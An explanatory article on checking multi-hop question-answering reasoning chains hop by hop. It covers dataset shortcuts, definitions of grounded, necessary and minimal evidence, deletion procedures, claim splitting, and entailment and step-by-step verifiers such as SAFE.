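# Checking multi-hop reasoning chains hop by hop: whether each step is supported, necessary and non-redundant

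## What a multi-hop chain is and what each hop can be tested for

Multi-hop question answering means answering a question by joining facts from several places. For example, to answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Each of these steps is a hop, and the hops in order form a reasoning chain. Because every hop rests on its own piece of evidence, a person or a program can check the chain one hop at a time. Researchers run such checks to learn whether a language model reached its answer by reasoning, and to remove bad chains from datasets before training models on them.

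A hop has no fixed size. In some datasets it leads from one document to another, and in others from one section of a long document to the next (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022). *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, the source of this observation, also leaves the size open in its formal definition, where a context is any independent piece of information. Given a question and a set of contexts, an answer is correct if some subset of two or more contexts entails that it answers the question. The minimum of two is meant to exclude single-hop questions, but taken literally it is too weak. If one passage settles the question alone, that passage plus any other also settles it. Excluding such questions also requires that no smaller set is enough, and much of the work of checking chains goes into testing that condition.

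Most of the vocabulary comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 questions. Crowd workers were shown pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked to write questions that required both. The two paragraphs behind a question are its gold evidence, and the workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer. In one of the two test settings, a model receives the gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors, which a search program picked because they share words with the question. The entity that links the two gold paragraphs, Thom Yorke in the example, is the bridge entity. A smaller group of questions compares two entities instead ("Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?").

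Any test of a chain involves a solver and a verifier. The solver is the model that has to answer the question. The verifier is the model, program or person that accepts or rejects a hop, a written step or a whole chain.

### Why a right answer is not enough

Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of their test sets. They set aside 18,089 mostly single-hop questions, drew their test questions from those their own model could not answer, and judged by hand that 92% of the development questions were multi-hop. In 2019 three groups showed that many of the questions still had shorter solutions.

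Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a solver that could not combine information across paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately and returned the answer from the one most likely to contain it. It scored 67 F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 100, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70. People could also answer questions without combining the gold paragraphs. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a second group scored 82 with one of the gold paragraphs withheld.

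Min and colleagues give the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, and from the bonobo to "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer without using the reserve. They sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed both hops. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, and 26 had redundant conditions, such as a long description of a company founder when the company had only one. Eight more were plain single-hop questions, and four had faulty annotations. Better distractors might fix questions like the bonobo one, but not the founder question, which stays single-hop whatever paragraphs surround it.

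The 92% and 27% counts probably measure different things. A question can have two parts, which a person reading it tends to notice, and still be answerable in one step from the ten paragraphs supplied. Min and colleagues also counted only bridge questions, and their solver did much worse on most comparison questions.

Tests on single sentences gave similar results. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model to pick the sentence containing the answer while scoring each sentence in isolation. It succeeded on 57% of questions in HotpotQA and 66% in WikiHop, an older multi-hop dataset, compared with 5% and 7% respectively for random picks. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions can be answered in a single hop. The paper's stronger evidence is that on WikiHop,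 which is multiple-choice, a model that saw the question and the options but no documents chose correctly 60% of the time.

These experiments showed that shortcuts existed. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether an ordinary solver, free to use all the documents, took them. They define a reasoning shortcut as a pattern that lets a reader skip the first hop, and they found one in 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions. They then added documents that fit the shortcut but lead to a false answer. The true answer remained valid, so a reader who followed both hops could still find it. The solver's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%, and training on such documents raised it to 37.7%. Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery with their own adversarial distractors, from 47 to 60 F1 after retraining, and concluded that the new distractors still allowed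 single-hop solutions.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *REALHOP* that current models, like the solvers of 2019, still often answer correctly after the evidence for a hop is removed. They name three ways a model may bypass the intended chain: remembering the answer, finding evidence that the annotators missed, or following a surface cue.

### A worked example

An invented question will do for the definitions. In which country was the director of a certain film born? The evidence consists of three sentences:

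- e1: Lind directed the film.
- e2: Lind was born in Turku.
- e3: Turku is in Finland.

The context also includes the film's release year, 1994. Suppose a model writes out six steps and answers "Finland". Three of the steps correspond to the three hops. The other three are padding, and each has a different defect.

| Written step | Does the evidence support it? | Is it new, given the earlier steps? | Does the answer need its content? |
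|---|---|---|---|
| Lind directed the film. | yes | yes | yes |
| The film came out in 1994. | yes | yes | **no** |
| Lind was born in Turku. | yes | yes | yes |
| Lind's birthplace was Turku. | yes | **no** | yes |
| Lind grew up speaking Swedish. | **no** | yes | no |
| Turku is in Finland. | yes | yes | yes |

The release year is grounded, but the answer doesn't depend on it. A verifier that only compares steps with the evidence will correctly pass it, since it is true and the context supports it. The repeated birthplace also passes that comparison, and its content matters to the answer, so detecting the repetition requires comparing it with the earlier steps. The remark about Swedish is the only one of the three that fails the grounding test. The answer doesn't depend on it either, but an ungrounded step can still be necessary. For example, if e3 had been missing from the context, "Turku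 is in Finland" would have been true and necessary but ungrounded. A step is grounded when the supplied evidence supports it, which is different from being true.

### Definitions

Let C be the set of evidence items in the context and a the answer. S ⊨ a means that the items in S together establish a as the answer, and S ⊭ a means that they do not. C − W is C with the items in W removed. For a hop h, W<sub>h</sub> is the evidence that h relies on. R is the set of steps a model has written.

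| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded (a step s) | the evidence given supports the step | C ⊨ s |
| Sufficient (a set S) | the items together establish the answer | S ⊨ a |
| Necessary in content (a hop h) | without the hop's evidence, the rest no longer establishes the answer | C ⊨ a, but C − W<sub>h</sub> ⊭ a |
| Necessary in behaviour (a hop h, for one solver) | the solver is right with the hop's evidence and wrong without it | solver(C) = a, but solver(C − W<sub>h</sub>) ≠ a |
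| Redundant (a step s) | the written chain loses nothing without the step | R ⊨ a and R − {s} ⊨ a |
| Minimal (a set M) | sufficient, and no smaller set inside it is | M ⊨ a, and M′ ⊭ a for every proper subset M′ of M |

Tao and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of necessity, though they call the first one conceptual. In the film example, nothing in the context connects Turku to Finland without e3, so the hop is necessary in content. But almost any language model has already learned where Turku is and will answer "Finland" without e3, so for such a model the hop is not necessary in behaviour. Whether this is a defect in the question depends on the question's purpose. Mavi and colleagues note that their definition could admit outside knowledge as an extra set of contexts. If that set included Finnish geography, e3 would no longer be necessary in content either.

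The chain states the birthplace twice. Either statement is redundant, since the chain still holds if one is removed, but the hop they both express is necessary. A verifier that marks all redundant steps first and then deletes them together will remove both statements and break the chain, so it has to test again after each deletion.

"Sufficient" also has a second, numerical meaning in this literature. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and proposed two scores for the passages that a model offers as its reasons. Call the full input x, the offered passages r, and the probability that the model gives to its original answer m(·). Then

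comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x − r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the offered passages are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only those passages remain, so a low value is good, despite the name. Suppose r = {e1, e2, e3} and the solver gives "Finland" a probability of 0.95 on the full input, 0.92 on r alone and 0.15 on everything except r. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 and sufficiency 0.03, which is close to ideal. Because both scores describe a model's behaviour, a model could score well on both with passages that establish nothing, if it had learned to react to them.

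### Several routes to one answer

Now add a fourth sentence to the context.

- e4: Lind is a Finnish-born director.

The answer is the same, but there are now two ways to reach it. {e1, e2, e3} is still sufficient, and removing any member breaks the chain. {e1, e4} is also sufficient, because Lind directed the film and is Finnish-born. Neither e1 nor e4 is enough alone, so both sets are minimal even though they differ in size. If the question was designed to need three hops, {e1, e4} is a shortcut.

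Leave-one-out, the obvious test for necessity, can classify several items as unnecessary even when they can't all be removed together. The test is to remove one item, keep the rest, and check whether they still give the answer. If e2 or e3 is removed, e1 and e4 still give the answer. If e4 is removed, the original chain is intact. The test therefore classifies e2, e3 and e4 as unnecessary, but removing all three leaves only e1, which doesn't establish where Lind was born.

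Philosophers and lawyers call this pattern overdetermination. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to burn the forest. Removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so a simple "but for" test identifies neither as a cause. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), authors commonly speak of overdetermination when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome. The two sets in the fire example have no member in common, but those in the film example share e1, which is why e1 still passes leave-one-out.

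The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports it, a condition is a cause if some set of existing conditions was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that condition. When the test is applied to evidence, an item passes if it belongs to at least one minimal set. Leave-one-out is stricter, because an item must belong to every minimal set to pass. Halpern also describes a graded measure, degree of responsibility, that he developed with Hana Chockler. An item's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that item. In an election won 11–0, each winning vote has degree 1/6, because five other votes would have to switch before it became decisive. The degree of e2 is 1/2,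 because removing e4 is enough to make the outcome depend on e2.

| Item | Does the answer survive its removal? | In at least one minimal set? | In every minimal set? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (director) | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| e2 (born in Turku) | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| e3 (Turku in Finland) | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| e4 (Finnish-born) | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| release year | yes | no | no | 0 |

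Leave-one-out cannot distinguish e2 from the release year. This is a serious weakness in a tool for pruning chains, and one reason some pruning methods use graded measures such as the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

The removal test is inconclusive only when it finds a hop unnecessary, because the hop may be idle or may merely have a substitute elsewhere in the context. If removing each hop of an intended chain on its own loses the answer, then every sufficient set must contain all of those hops, and the context offers no way around any of them. This assumes that extra evidence never spoils a sufficient set, an assumption examined below. A dataset builder who wants questions without shortcuts needs this guarantee, and checking it takes one test per hop.

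Stand-ins are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long PDF files for passages outside the annotated evidence that restate a fact needed to answer a question. In one test sample, 19.5% of the questions had such a copy. The share was higher for financial reports (14 of 26 questions), since these repeat the same figures in several statements. A language model annotated the copies. Two people rechecked 60 questions and found that most of the errors were missed copies, so 19.5% is probably too low. On questions with a copy, 41–56% of the correct answers from four models stayed correct when only the annotated passage was masked, but not when every known copy was masked as well. Someone who masked only the annotated passage would have wrongly concluded that those answers did not depend on the document.

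Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact it states, and which passage the model actually read. Removing one passage tests the first, and removing every passage that states the fact tests the second. Neither test shows which passage the model read, and if two passages state the same fact, no combination of removals will. *Cited but Unused* (2026) confirms that single deletions reveal little about the source of a claim. Across six models, the drop in likelihood after removing a passage separated claims by their true source with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper explains, as the film example suggests, that a model with redundant evidence can produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source drove the claim.

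Redundant evidence can also distort the ERASER scores. Comprehensiveness removes all the offered passages together, which accounts for copies among them but not for evidence elsewhere in the context. If {e1, e2, e3} is offered again, now with e4 in the context, e4 remains after the removal. It does not establish the answer, because nothing connects Lind to this film any more. But a solver given one director and one country will very likely guess "Finland", much as Min and colleagues' readers found the only animal. If its confidence stays at 0.75, comprehensiveness falls from 0.80 to 0.20, although the chain is as good as before. For some of their datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore asked annotators to mark all the supporting evidence, which in the film example would be all four sentences.

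### Reducing evidence to a minimal set

Given a context that is sufficient but cluttered, a simple procedure finds a minimal set inside it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use it to find which input features are enough to fix a classifier's prediction, and it carries over to evidence unchanged:

1. Start with the whole set, T = C, after checking that it is sufficient.
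2. Take the next item x and test whether T − {x} is still sufficient.
3. If it is, drop x for good. If it is not, keep x for good.
4. Repeat until every item has had its turn, and return T.

The procedure makes one pass, testing each item once. It differs from leave-one-out only in that it keeps earlier deletions in place during each test, so it can never delete both of two items that can replace each other.

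With the four film sentences, the result depends on the order in which the procedure considers them. If it considers e4 before e2 and e3, it removes e4 and must keep the others, leaving {e1, e2, e3}. If it considers e2 or e3 before e4, it removes that sentence, e4 becomes indispensable, and the result is {e1, e4}. A random order gives the intended three-hop chain one time in three. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) likewise observes that greedy deletion in logic can give different results in different orders, each minimal.

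The guarantee of minimality assumes that adding evidence to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, calls such a property monotone, meaning that if it holds for a set, it holds for every set that contains it. Let M be the set that the procedure returns, and let x be any item in it. The procedure kept x because the current set without x was insufficient. Later deletions could only shrink the current set, so M without x is a subset of that insufficient set and, by monotonicity, is also insufficient. Every smaller set inside M lacks at least one item of M, so it is contained in one of these insufficient sets and is insufficient too.

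Strict logical deduction is monotone, meaning that new premises never invalidate a conclusion, but much of what people infer from text is not. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call these non-monotone inferences defeasible in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*. For example, someone who has seen parrots and eagles might conclude that birds fly, then withdraw that conclusion after learning about ostriches.

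The film example can also fail in this way if we leave out e4 and add two notes to e1, e2 and e3. The first note is "There are two directors called Lind, and e1 refers to the younger." The second is the same sentence with e2 in place of e1. With neither note, a reader assumes Lind is one person and answers "Finland". With both, the reader can confirm that e1 and e2 concern the same Lind. With only one, the reader knows there are two Linds but cannot tell whether e1 and e2 refer to the same one. The procedure therefore keeps each note, because removing either one alone leaves the rest insufficient. It also keeps each of the three facts for the same reason. It returns all five sentences, although the three facts would have been enough, and changing the order or running a second pass will not help.

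Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, call such a set locally minimal because no single item can be removed from it, though several might be removable together. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) calls the same property 1-minimality, the term software engineers use when shrinking failing test programs. For decision trees, Izza and colleagues cite an experiment in which 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations were fully minimal, meaning that no group of items could be removed either. The result may not carry over to prose, where corrections, namesakes and exceptions are common.

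The assumption is even less reliable when the test is whether a particular solver answers correctly. Jiang and Bansal's solver lost more than a third of its correct answers when documents were added, even though its input still contained all the gold evidence. For such a solver, one-pass deletion may therefore return a set containing passages that serve only to offset the effect of others.

A minimal set is also not necessarily the smallest one. {e1, e2, e3} is minimal, but {e1, e4} is smaller. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) draws the same distinction for explanations of classifiers, where one prediction can have several minimal explanations of different sizes. Finding the smallest set is harder because finding one minimal set reveals little about the others, and a smaller one may share hardly any members with it. Ignatiev and colleagues say that finding a minimal set takes one test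 per item, while the number of tests needed to find the smallest can grow exponentially. With ten paragraphs, finding a minimal set takes ten tests, but finding the smallest means considering 1,023 non-empty combinations. With twenty paragraphs, there are more than a million combinations.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, studied this problem for sentences that support a factual claim. They show that it is NP-hard by relating it to set cover, the problem of covering a list of requirements with as few sets as possible. In their method, a language model judges whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The method then combines the partly supporting sentences into pairs, then into larger groups, and stops at the first size at which some group fully supports the claim. On claims from Wikipedia, the group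 it ranked first exactly matched one chosen by a human annotator 64% of the time, compared with 46% when they simply prompted the model to name the group. On biomedical claims, the figures were 59% and 24%.

Even the human reference in that comparison is incomplete. Li and colleagues observe that people are good at finding one plausible group but struggle to find them all, and that different annotators propose different groups. They consider their method too slow for a working product and better suited to building datasets. The extra search is useful there because a builder who runs one-pass deletion in an unlucky order gets only {e1, e2, e3}, the three hops the question was meant to have, and never learns that e4 can bypass two of them.

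## Checking a hop against its evidence

The definitions above all use the relation ⊨ without saying how to determine whether it holds. In practice a verifier decides, usually one claim at a time. The full check has five stages: splitting the reasoning into single claims, replacing pronouns and vague names, picking the evidence for each claim, testing whether that evidence and the hops already accepted support it, and recording the kind of failure if they don't. Most research concerns the fourth stage, but a verifier can judge a claim correctly and still be wrong about the chain because of a mistake at another stage.

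### Splitting the reasoning into claims

Models rarely write one hop per sentence. For the film question, a model might write, "Lind, who was born in Turku, directed the film, so the director comes from Finland." This sentence states two hops, that Lind directed the film and that Lind was born in Turku, and leaves out a third, that Turku is in Finland. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which hop had failed. Whoever splits the sentence has to add the missing hop so that it is checked too.

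It isn't obvious where to stop splitting a claim. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state, but each of those could be split again, down to "California exists". They therefore judge extracted claims by other standards: whether the source text entails them, whether they cover everything checkable in it, and whether each makes sense out of context. Reasoning chains have a more natural stopping point, because a hop is one move that uses one piece of evidence.

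Splitting a claim does not always improve the verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking whole claims with checking the two to four atomic facts inside each. GPT-4's results hardly changed, smaller specialised checkers had mixed results, and checking the facts separately took two to four times as long. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier.

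In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) found that splitting claims into parts can make checking them less accurate. They divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had language models look for evidence on each part separately. With one model on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. A passage can match a fragment such as "in 1994" while describing a different event. When the same model then compared the extracted evidence with the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had reduced accuracy, this second step recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

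*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026), a study of rumours on Twitter, explains much of the disagreement. It split 399 rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. Splitting improved the verdicts on the rumours when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but made no difference or worsened them when the evidence for the whole rumour was repeated after every sub-claim. In the main comparison the model also received the correct verdict on each sub-claim, so the improvement is a best case. The result still favours splitting by hops, because each hop has its own evidence, whereas the "when" and "where" of a single event often come from the same sentence.

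### Pronouns and names

A verifier can't check "He was born in Turku" until the pronoun is replaced with a name. In Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, a language model makes such replacements and checks whether the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. If it doesn't, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence. Skipping the sentence works for fact-checking an article, but in a reasoning chain later hops may depend on the ambiguous one, so a verifier would have to send it back for rewriting.

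The harder problem is how much context to add. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest adding all of it and seeing whether the verdict changes. In one of their examples, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a discussion of electric vehicles, and a checker might mark it false after finding that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. By contrast, "the court" needs no further description in a claim that it halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), a claim should single out its entities but otherwise stay short, so that many documents could support it. "Lind, the film's director" meets both conditions, but if the claim also gave Lind's age, e1 and e2 would no longer support all of it.

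Confusing two entities is especially damaging in a multi-hop chain because a shared entity joins each hop to the next. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (*SAFE*, 2026) found an example while checking existing multi-hop datasets. The question asks where the painter of an allegory died. One passage attributes the painting to Lorenzo Costa the Elder, and another describes his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger, who worked in Mantua. The dataset gives "Mantua" as the answer. A verifier that shortened both names to "Lorenzo Costa" could find a passage for each hop without detecting that the passages are about different men.

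### Testing the claim

No sentence in the film example states that the director was born in Finland. That conclusion follows from e3 together with the two earlier hops, so the verifier needs those hops as premises. It should use only the ones it has already accepted. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, write this rule for reasoning laid out as a graph, where each statement c has a set of direct premises Pred(c):

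T(c) = (T(p) for every p in Pred(c)) and Verify(c | Pred(c))

A hop c passes, written T(c), if all its premises have passed and the inference from them is sound. Without the first condition, a false hop can support whatever follows from it. For example, if a model wrongly writes that Lind was born in Stockholm, "the director was born in Sweden" follows, and a verifier that takes the earlier hop as given will accept it.

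A verifier can check a statement against its direct premises alone or against everything accepted so far. Fang and colleagues supplied only the direct premises for sums, where it is clear which numbers each sum uses. For mathematical solutions written in prose, they supplied every accepted paragraph. This worked better than a method that first tries to extract the minimal premises, probably because the extraction goes wrong. They did not test documents, where long contexts also contain distractors.

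One of the three kinds of verifier in common use is an entailment model, usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *ReCEval* (2023) scores a step by the probability that its premises entail its conclusion, and gives a neutral conclusion a low score because the writer may have invented it. The paper also notes that people leave out premises in ordinary writing, so a strict test will reject some acceptable steps.

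Entailment models are also sensitive to wording. Kumar (2026) warns in *Verification Without Sufficiency* that a hypothesis about the passage, such as "this text contains information about Lind's birthplace", mostly tests whether the passage is on the right topic. The hypothesis should be a statement about the world, such as "Lind was born in Turku."

A general language model can do the same job if a prompt gives it the claim, the evidence and the criteria. It handles loose phrasing better and can explain its verdict. On 80 extracted claims, Metropolitansky and Larson disagreed with their prompted model five times and with an entailment model 12 or 32 times, depending on its setup. However, a large model may accept the hop from Turku to Finland from memory when e3 is missing, even when instructed not to use outside knowledge.

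The third option is to compare triples. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Turku, located in, Finland). A program extracts triples from the evidence, merges different names for the same entity, and looks for the triple that the hop expresses. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) mapped models' written reasoning onto stored triples and found that the models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Triples make it easy to see whether the subject, the relation or the object is wrong. But extraction can miss a fact that the text plainly states, and then the verifier rejects a sound hop. Kwon and colleagues' extraction pipeline rejected a question about a judge on *Dancing with the Stars*, although the passages gave his date of birth and his role on the show.

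### Recording the kind of failure

A verdict of "unsupported" covers several different problems. Dey and Collomosse distinguish four, which in the film example might look like this:

- **Identity:** the passage is about another person called Lind.
- **Predicate:** the passage has the right Lind but the wrong relation, for example that Lind lived in Turku.
- **Aggregation:** each part of the claim has support, but from passages that describe different events.
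- **Undercutter:** a sentence supports the claim, but another one nearby corrects it.

These errors need different remedies. A checker needs another passage to resolve an identity error, but has to read more of the same passage to resolve an undercutter. Checking the parts separately cannot reveal an aggregation error, so the checker also has to examine the joined chain.

It also helps to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it does not settle. Akhter and colleagues found that when verdicts on sub-claims were unreliable, wrong verdicts harmed the final judgment more than abstentions did. A verifier should therefore be able to leave an uncertain hop undecided.

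### Why one passage at a time is not enough

Many retrieval systems run a similar check before a model writes any reasoning. They fetch passages for a question, score each one, and discard those with low scores. Kumar tested this kind of filter on multi-hop questions and found that it discarded much of the evidence needed to answer them.

The experiment used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and two other multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions take two to four hops and come with a sub-question for each hop. An entailment model with 184 million parameters scored every paragraph against the question rewritten as a statement, so that "Who directed Inception?" became "a person directed Inception". In a second version, Kumar put the correct answer in the statement. A real filter would not have the answer, so this version shows roughly the best the method could do.

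The results are AUC values (called AUROC above). Here, AUC is the probability that a random gold paragraph scores higher than a random distractor, so 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the ranking, so changing the filter's cut-off does not affect it. The last row of the table is a control with 300 SQuAD questions, where a single paragraph contains the answer.

| Dataset | Entailment, question as a statement | Entailment, correct answer inserted | Similarity to the question |
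|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.887 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.807 |
| MuSiQue | 0.560 | 0.632 | 0.762 |
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.933 |

Kumar's abstract compares the multi-hop figures in the first column with 0.951 for SQuAD, but that figure is from the version with the answer inserted. The comparable SQuAD figure is 0.927, which still leaves a very large gap. Kumar acknowledges that SQuAD may be an unusually easy control because its gold paragraph always contains the answer.

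One HotpotQA question shows why the scores are so low. It asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One gold paragraph identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and the other gives Temple's position. Neither paragraph alone entails that the actress who played Corliss Archer held that position, just as neither e1 nor e2 alone entails that the film's director was born in Turku. The entailment model's low scores for both paragraphs are therefore correct, and the mistake is requiring each paragraph to support the whole answer.

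If that explanation is correct, giving the model both gold paragraphs together should raise the score. Kumar tried this on 200 HotpotQA questions, with the correct answer inserted. The average probability of entailment was 0.540 for the two gold paragraphs, 0.127 for one gold paragraph with a distractor, and 0.025 for two distractors. Longer text does not explain the gold pairs' higher score, since they were the shortest, averaging 148 words against 172 and 198 for the other two groups. The AUC rose from 0.664 for single paragraphs to 0.881 for pairs.

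The similarity scores in the last column mostly reflect which paragraph the question names, although they look better. On 2WikiMultihopQA questions that chain one fact to another, similarity picked out the paragraph about the named entity with an AUC of 0.979, but the paragraph containing the answer with an AUC of only 0.708. On comparison questions, which name both entities, both AUCs were about 0.97.

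Kumar then tested how the filter affects answers by giving a language model with 1.5 billion parameters either all five retrieved paragraphs or only those that passed the entailment filter. With the filter, the rate of exactly correct answers fell from 47.0% to 33.6% on HotpotQA, from 34.0% to 27.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 20.9% to 9.7% on the two-hop questions in MuSiQue. The filter kept an average of 1.2 paragraphs per question and discarded more than half of the gold ones. A more lenient cut-off would not have solved the problem, since only 16.1% of the gold paragraphs containing the answer in HotpotQA scored above 0.10.

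Filtering generally hurt larger models more, presumably because they could have used the missing evidence. On HotpotQA, the gap between the filter and the best practical alternative grew from 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 19.4 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The abstract's claim that filtering was significantly worse than no filtering in every condition is slightly too strong, because the filter came last in all conditions but one in the comparison of model sizes. Even the largest of these models is small, so the exact losses may not carry over to current systems.

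Scoring pairs of paragraphs reached an AUC of 0.811 without access to the answer, but it ranked the correct pair first only 44.4% of the time, and a selector based on these scores did no better than leaving the paragraphs unfiltered. Rewriting the question after the first hop did help. Once that hop has identified Shirley Temple, the question becomes which government position Shirley Temple held, and one paragraph is enough to answer it.

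Kumar tested this on MuSiQue by asking which paragraph supports a later hop. With the original question, the AUC was 0.546, close to chance. With the dataset's own sub-question, after filling in the answers to earlier hops, it was 0.840. The number of hops no longer made much difference, with 0.848, 0.849 and 0.804 at two, three and four hops. (The paper reports a "paired lift" of 0.355, but the difference between the two AUCs is 0.294.)

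A practical system has to write its own sub-questions. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model wrote them from the question alone, the AUC was 0.533, no better than before. It rose to 0.637 when the model also saw the top-ranked paragraph, which usually names the entity that the next hop is about. When that paragraph was not gold, the benefit disappeared. The method also worked only for two-hop questions, where the AUC was 0.710, compared with about 0.56 for three and four hops. The prompt asked for a single follow-up question, so writing one sub-question per hop might do better. Kumar did not test this or measure how many correct answers the repaired filter would restore.

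All the entailment scores come from one family of small models. A large language model would probably score single paragraphs better, partly because its training data may include who played Corliss Archer. That would make the filter more useful, but the paragraph alone would still not support the claim.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, also treat sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. They built 4,026 examples from HotpotQA, some with complete evidence, some with a missing hop or irrelevant passages, and some with an altered answer that the evidence contradicts. The verifier had to label each one "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages, over the three labels, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases. Averaging the scores of single passages gave a macro-F1 of 0.65. A model that read all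 the passages together reached 0.89, and a prompted GPT-4o, by now an old model, reached 0.73.

One result from Qiu and colleagues seems to contradict Kumar. A simple classifier that combined the single-passage scores, using features such as the number of supporting passages and whether any conflicted, also reached 0.90. The results probably differ because Kumar used a ready-made entailment model, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained theirs on examples in which each gold passage counted as support. Their model could learn to recognise a passage that contributes to an answer, and the classifier could add up the contributions. The result also depended partly on scores attached to the passages when the dataset was built, and without them it fell to 0.84. Judging the whole set helps a system decide whether to trust an answer, but it does not identify the hop that failed.

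### SAFE: checking each step as the model writes it

SAFE, a system by Kwon and colleagues, checks a chain while a model is still writing it, so that a bad hop can be corrected before later hops build on it. Each step must express a single triple, and the passages must support both entities and the relation between them. The triple format mainly keeps steps small. At this stage, the verifier is a language model that compares the step with the passages rather than looking it up in a stored graph.

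The protocol works as follows:

1. The solver writes one step. It may take one fact from one passage, draw one conclusion from earlier steps, or give the final answer.
2. The verifier reads the question, the passages, the earlier steps and the new one. It returns an error type or "correct", a diagnosis, and guidance for the next move.
3. If the step is correct, it stays, and the solver uses the guidance to write the next one.
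4. If the step is wrong, the solver rewrites it using the feedback. The system allows three retries and ten steps in all.

The verifier checks for errors in a fixed order and reports only the first it finds. The examples in the table apply the categories to the film question.

| Order | Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Procedural | repeated, off-topic or empty steps, and steps written after the answer is already settled | "The film came out in 1994." |
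| 2 | Attribution | facts that the passages contradict or do not contain, facts the solver overlooked, and facts about an entity not yet linked to the question | "Lind was born in Stockholm." |
| 3 | Logical | conclusions that do not follow from earlier steps | "Lind was born in Turku, which is in Finland, so the director was born in Sweden." |
| 4 | Final answer | answers that do not match the reasoning | "Turku" |

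After the procedural check, each step gets only the checks for its type. A fact taken from a passage gets the attribution checks, and a conclusion drawn from earlier steps gets the logical check. Final answers skip the procedural check and have their own checks.

Because of this order, SAFE would label "Lind grew up speaking Swedish" off-topic and never test its grounding, even though the evidence doesn't support it. Kwon and colleagues report that 64.1% of the errors SAFE detected were procedural, and conclude that many failures come from badly structured reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But some of the steps counted as procedural errors may also have been ungrounded.

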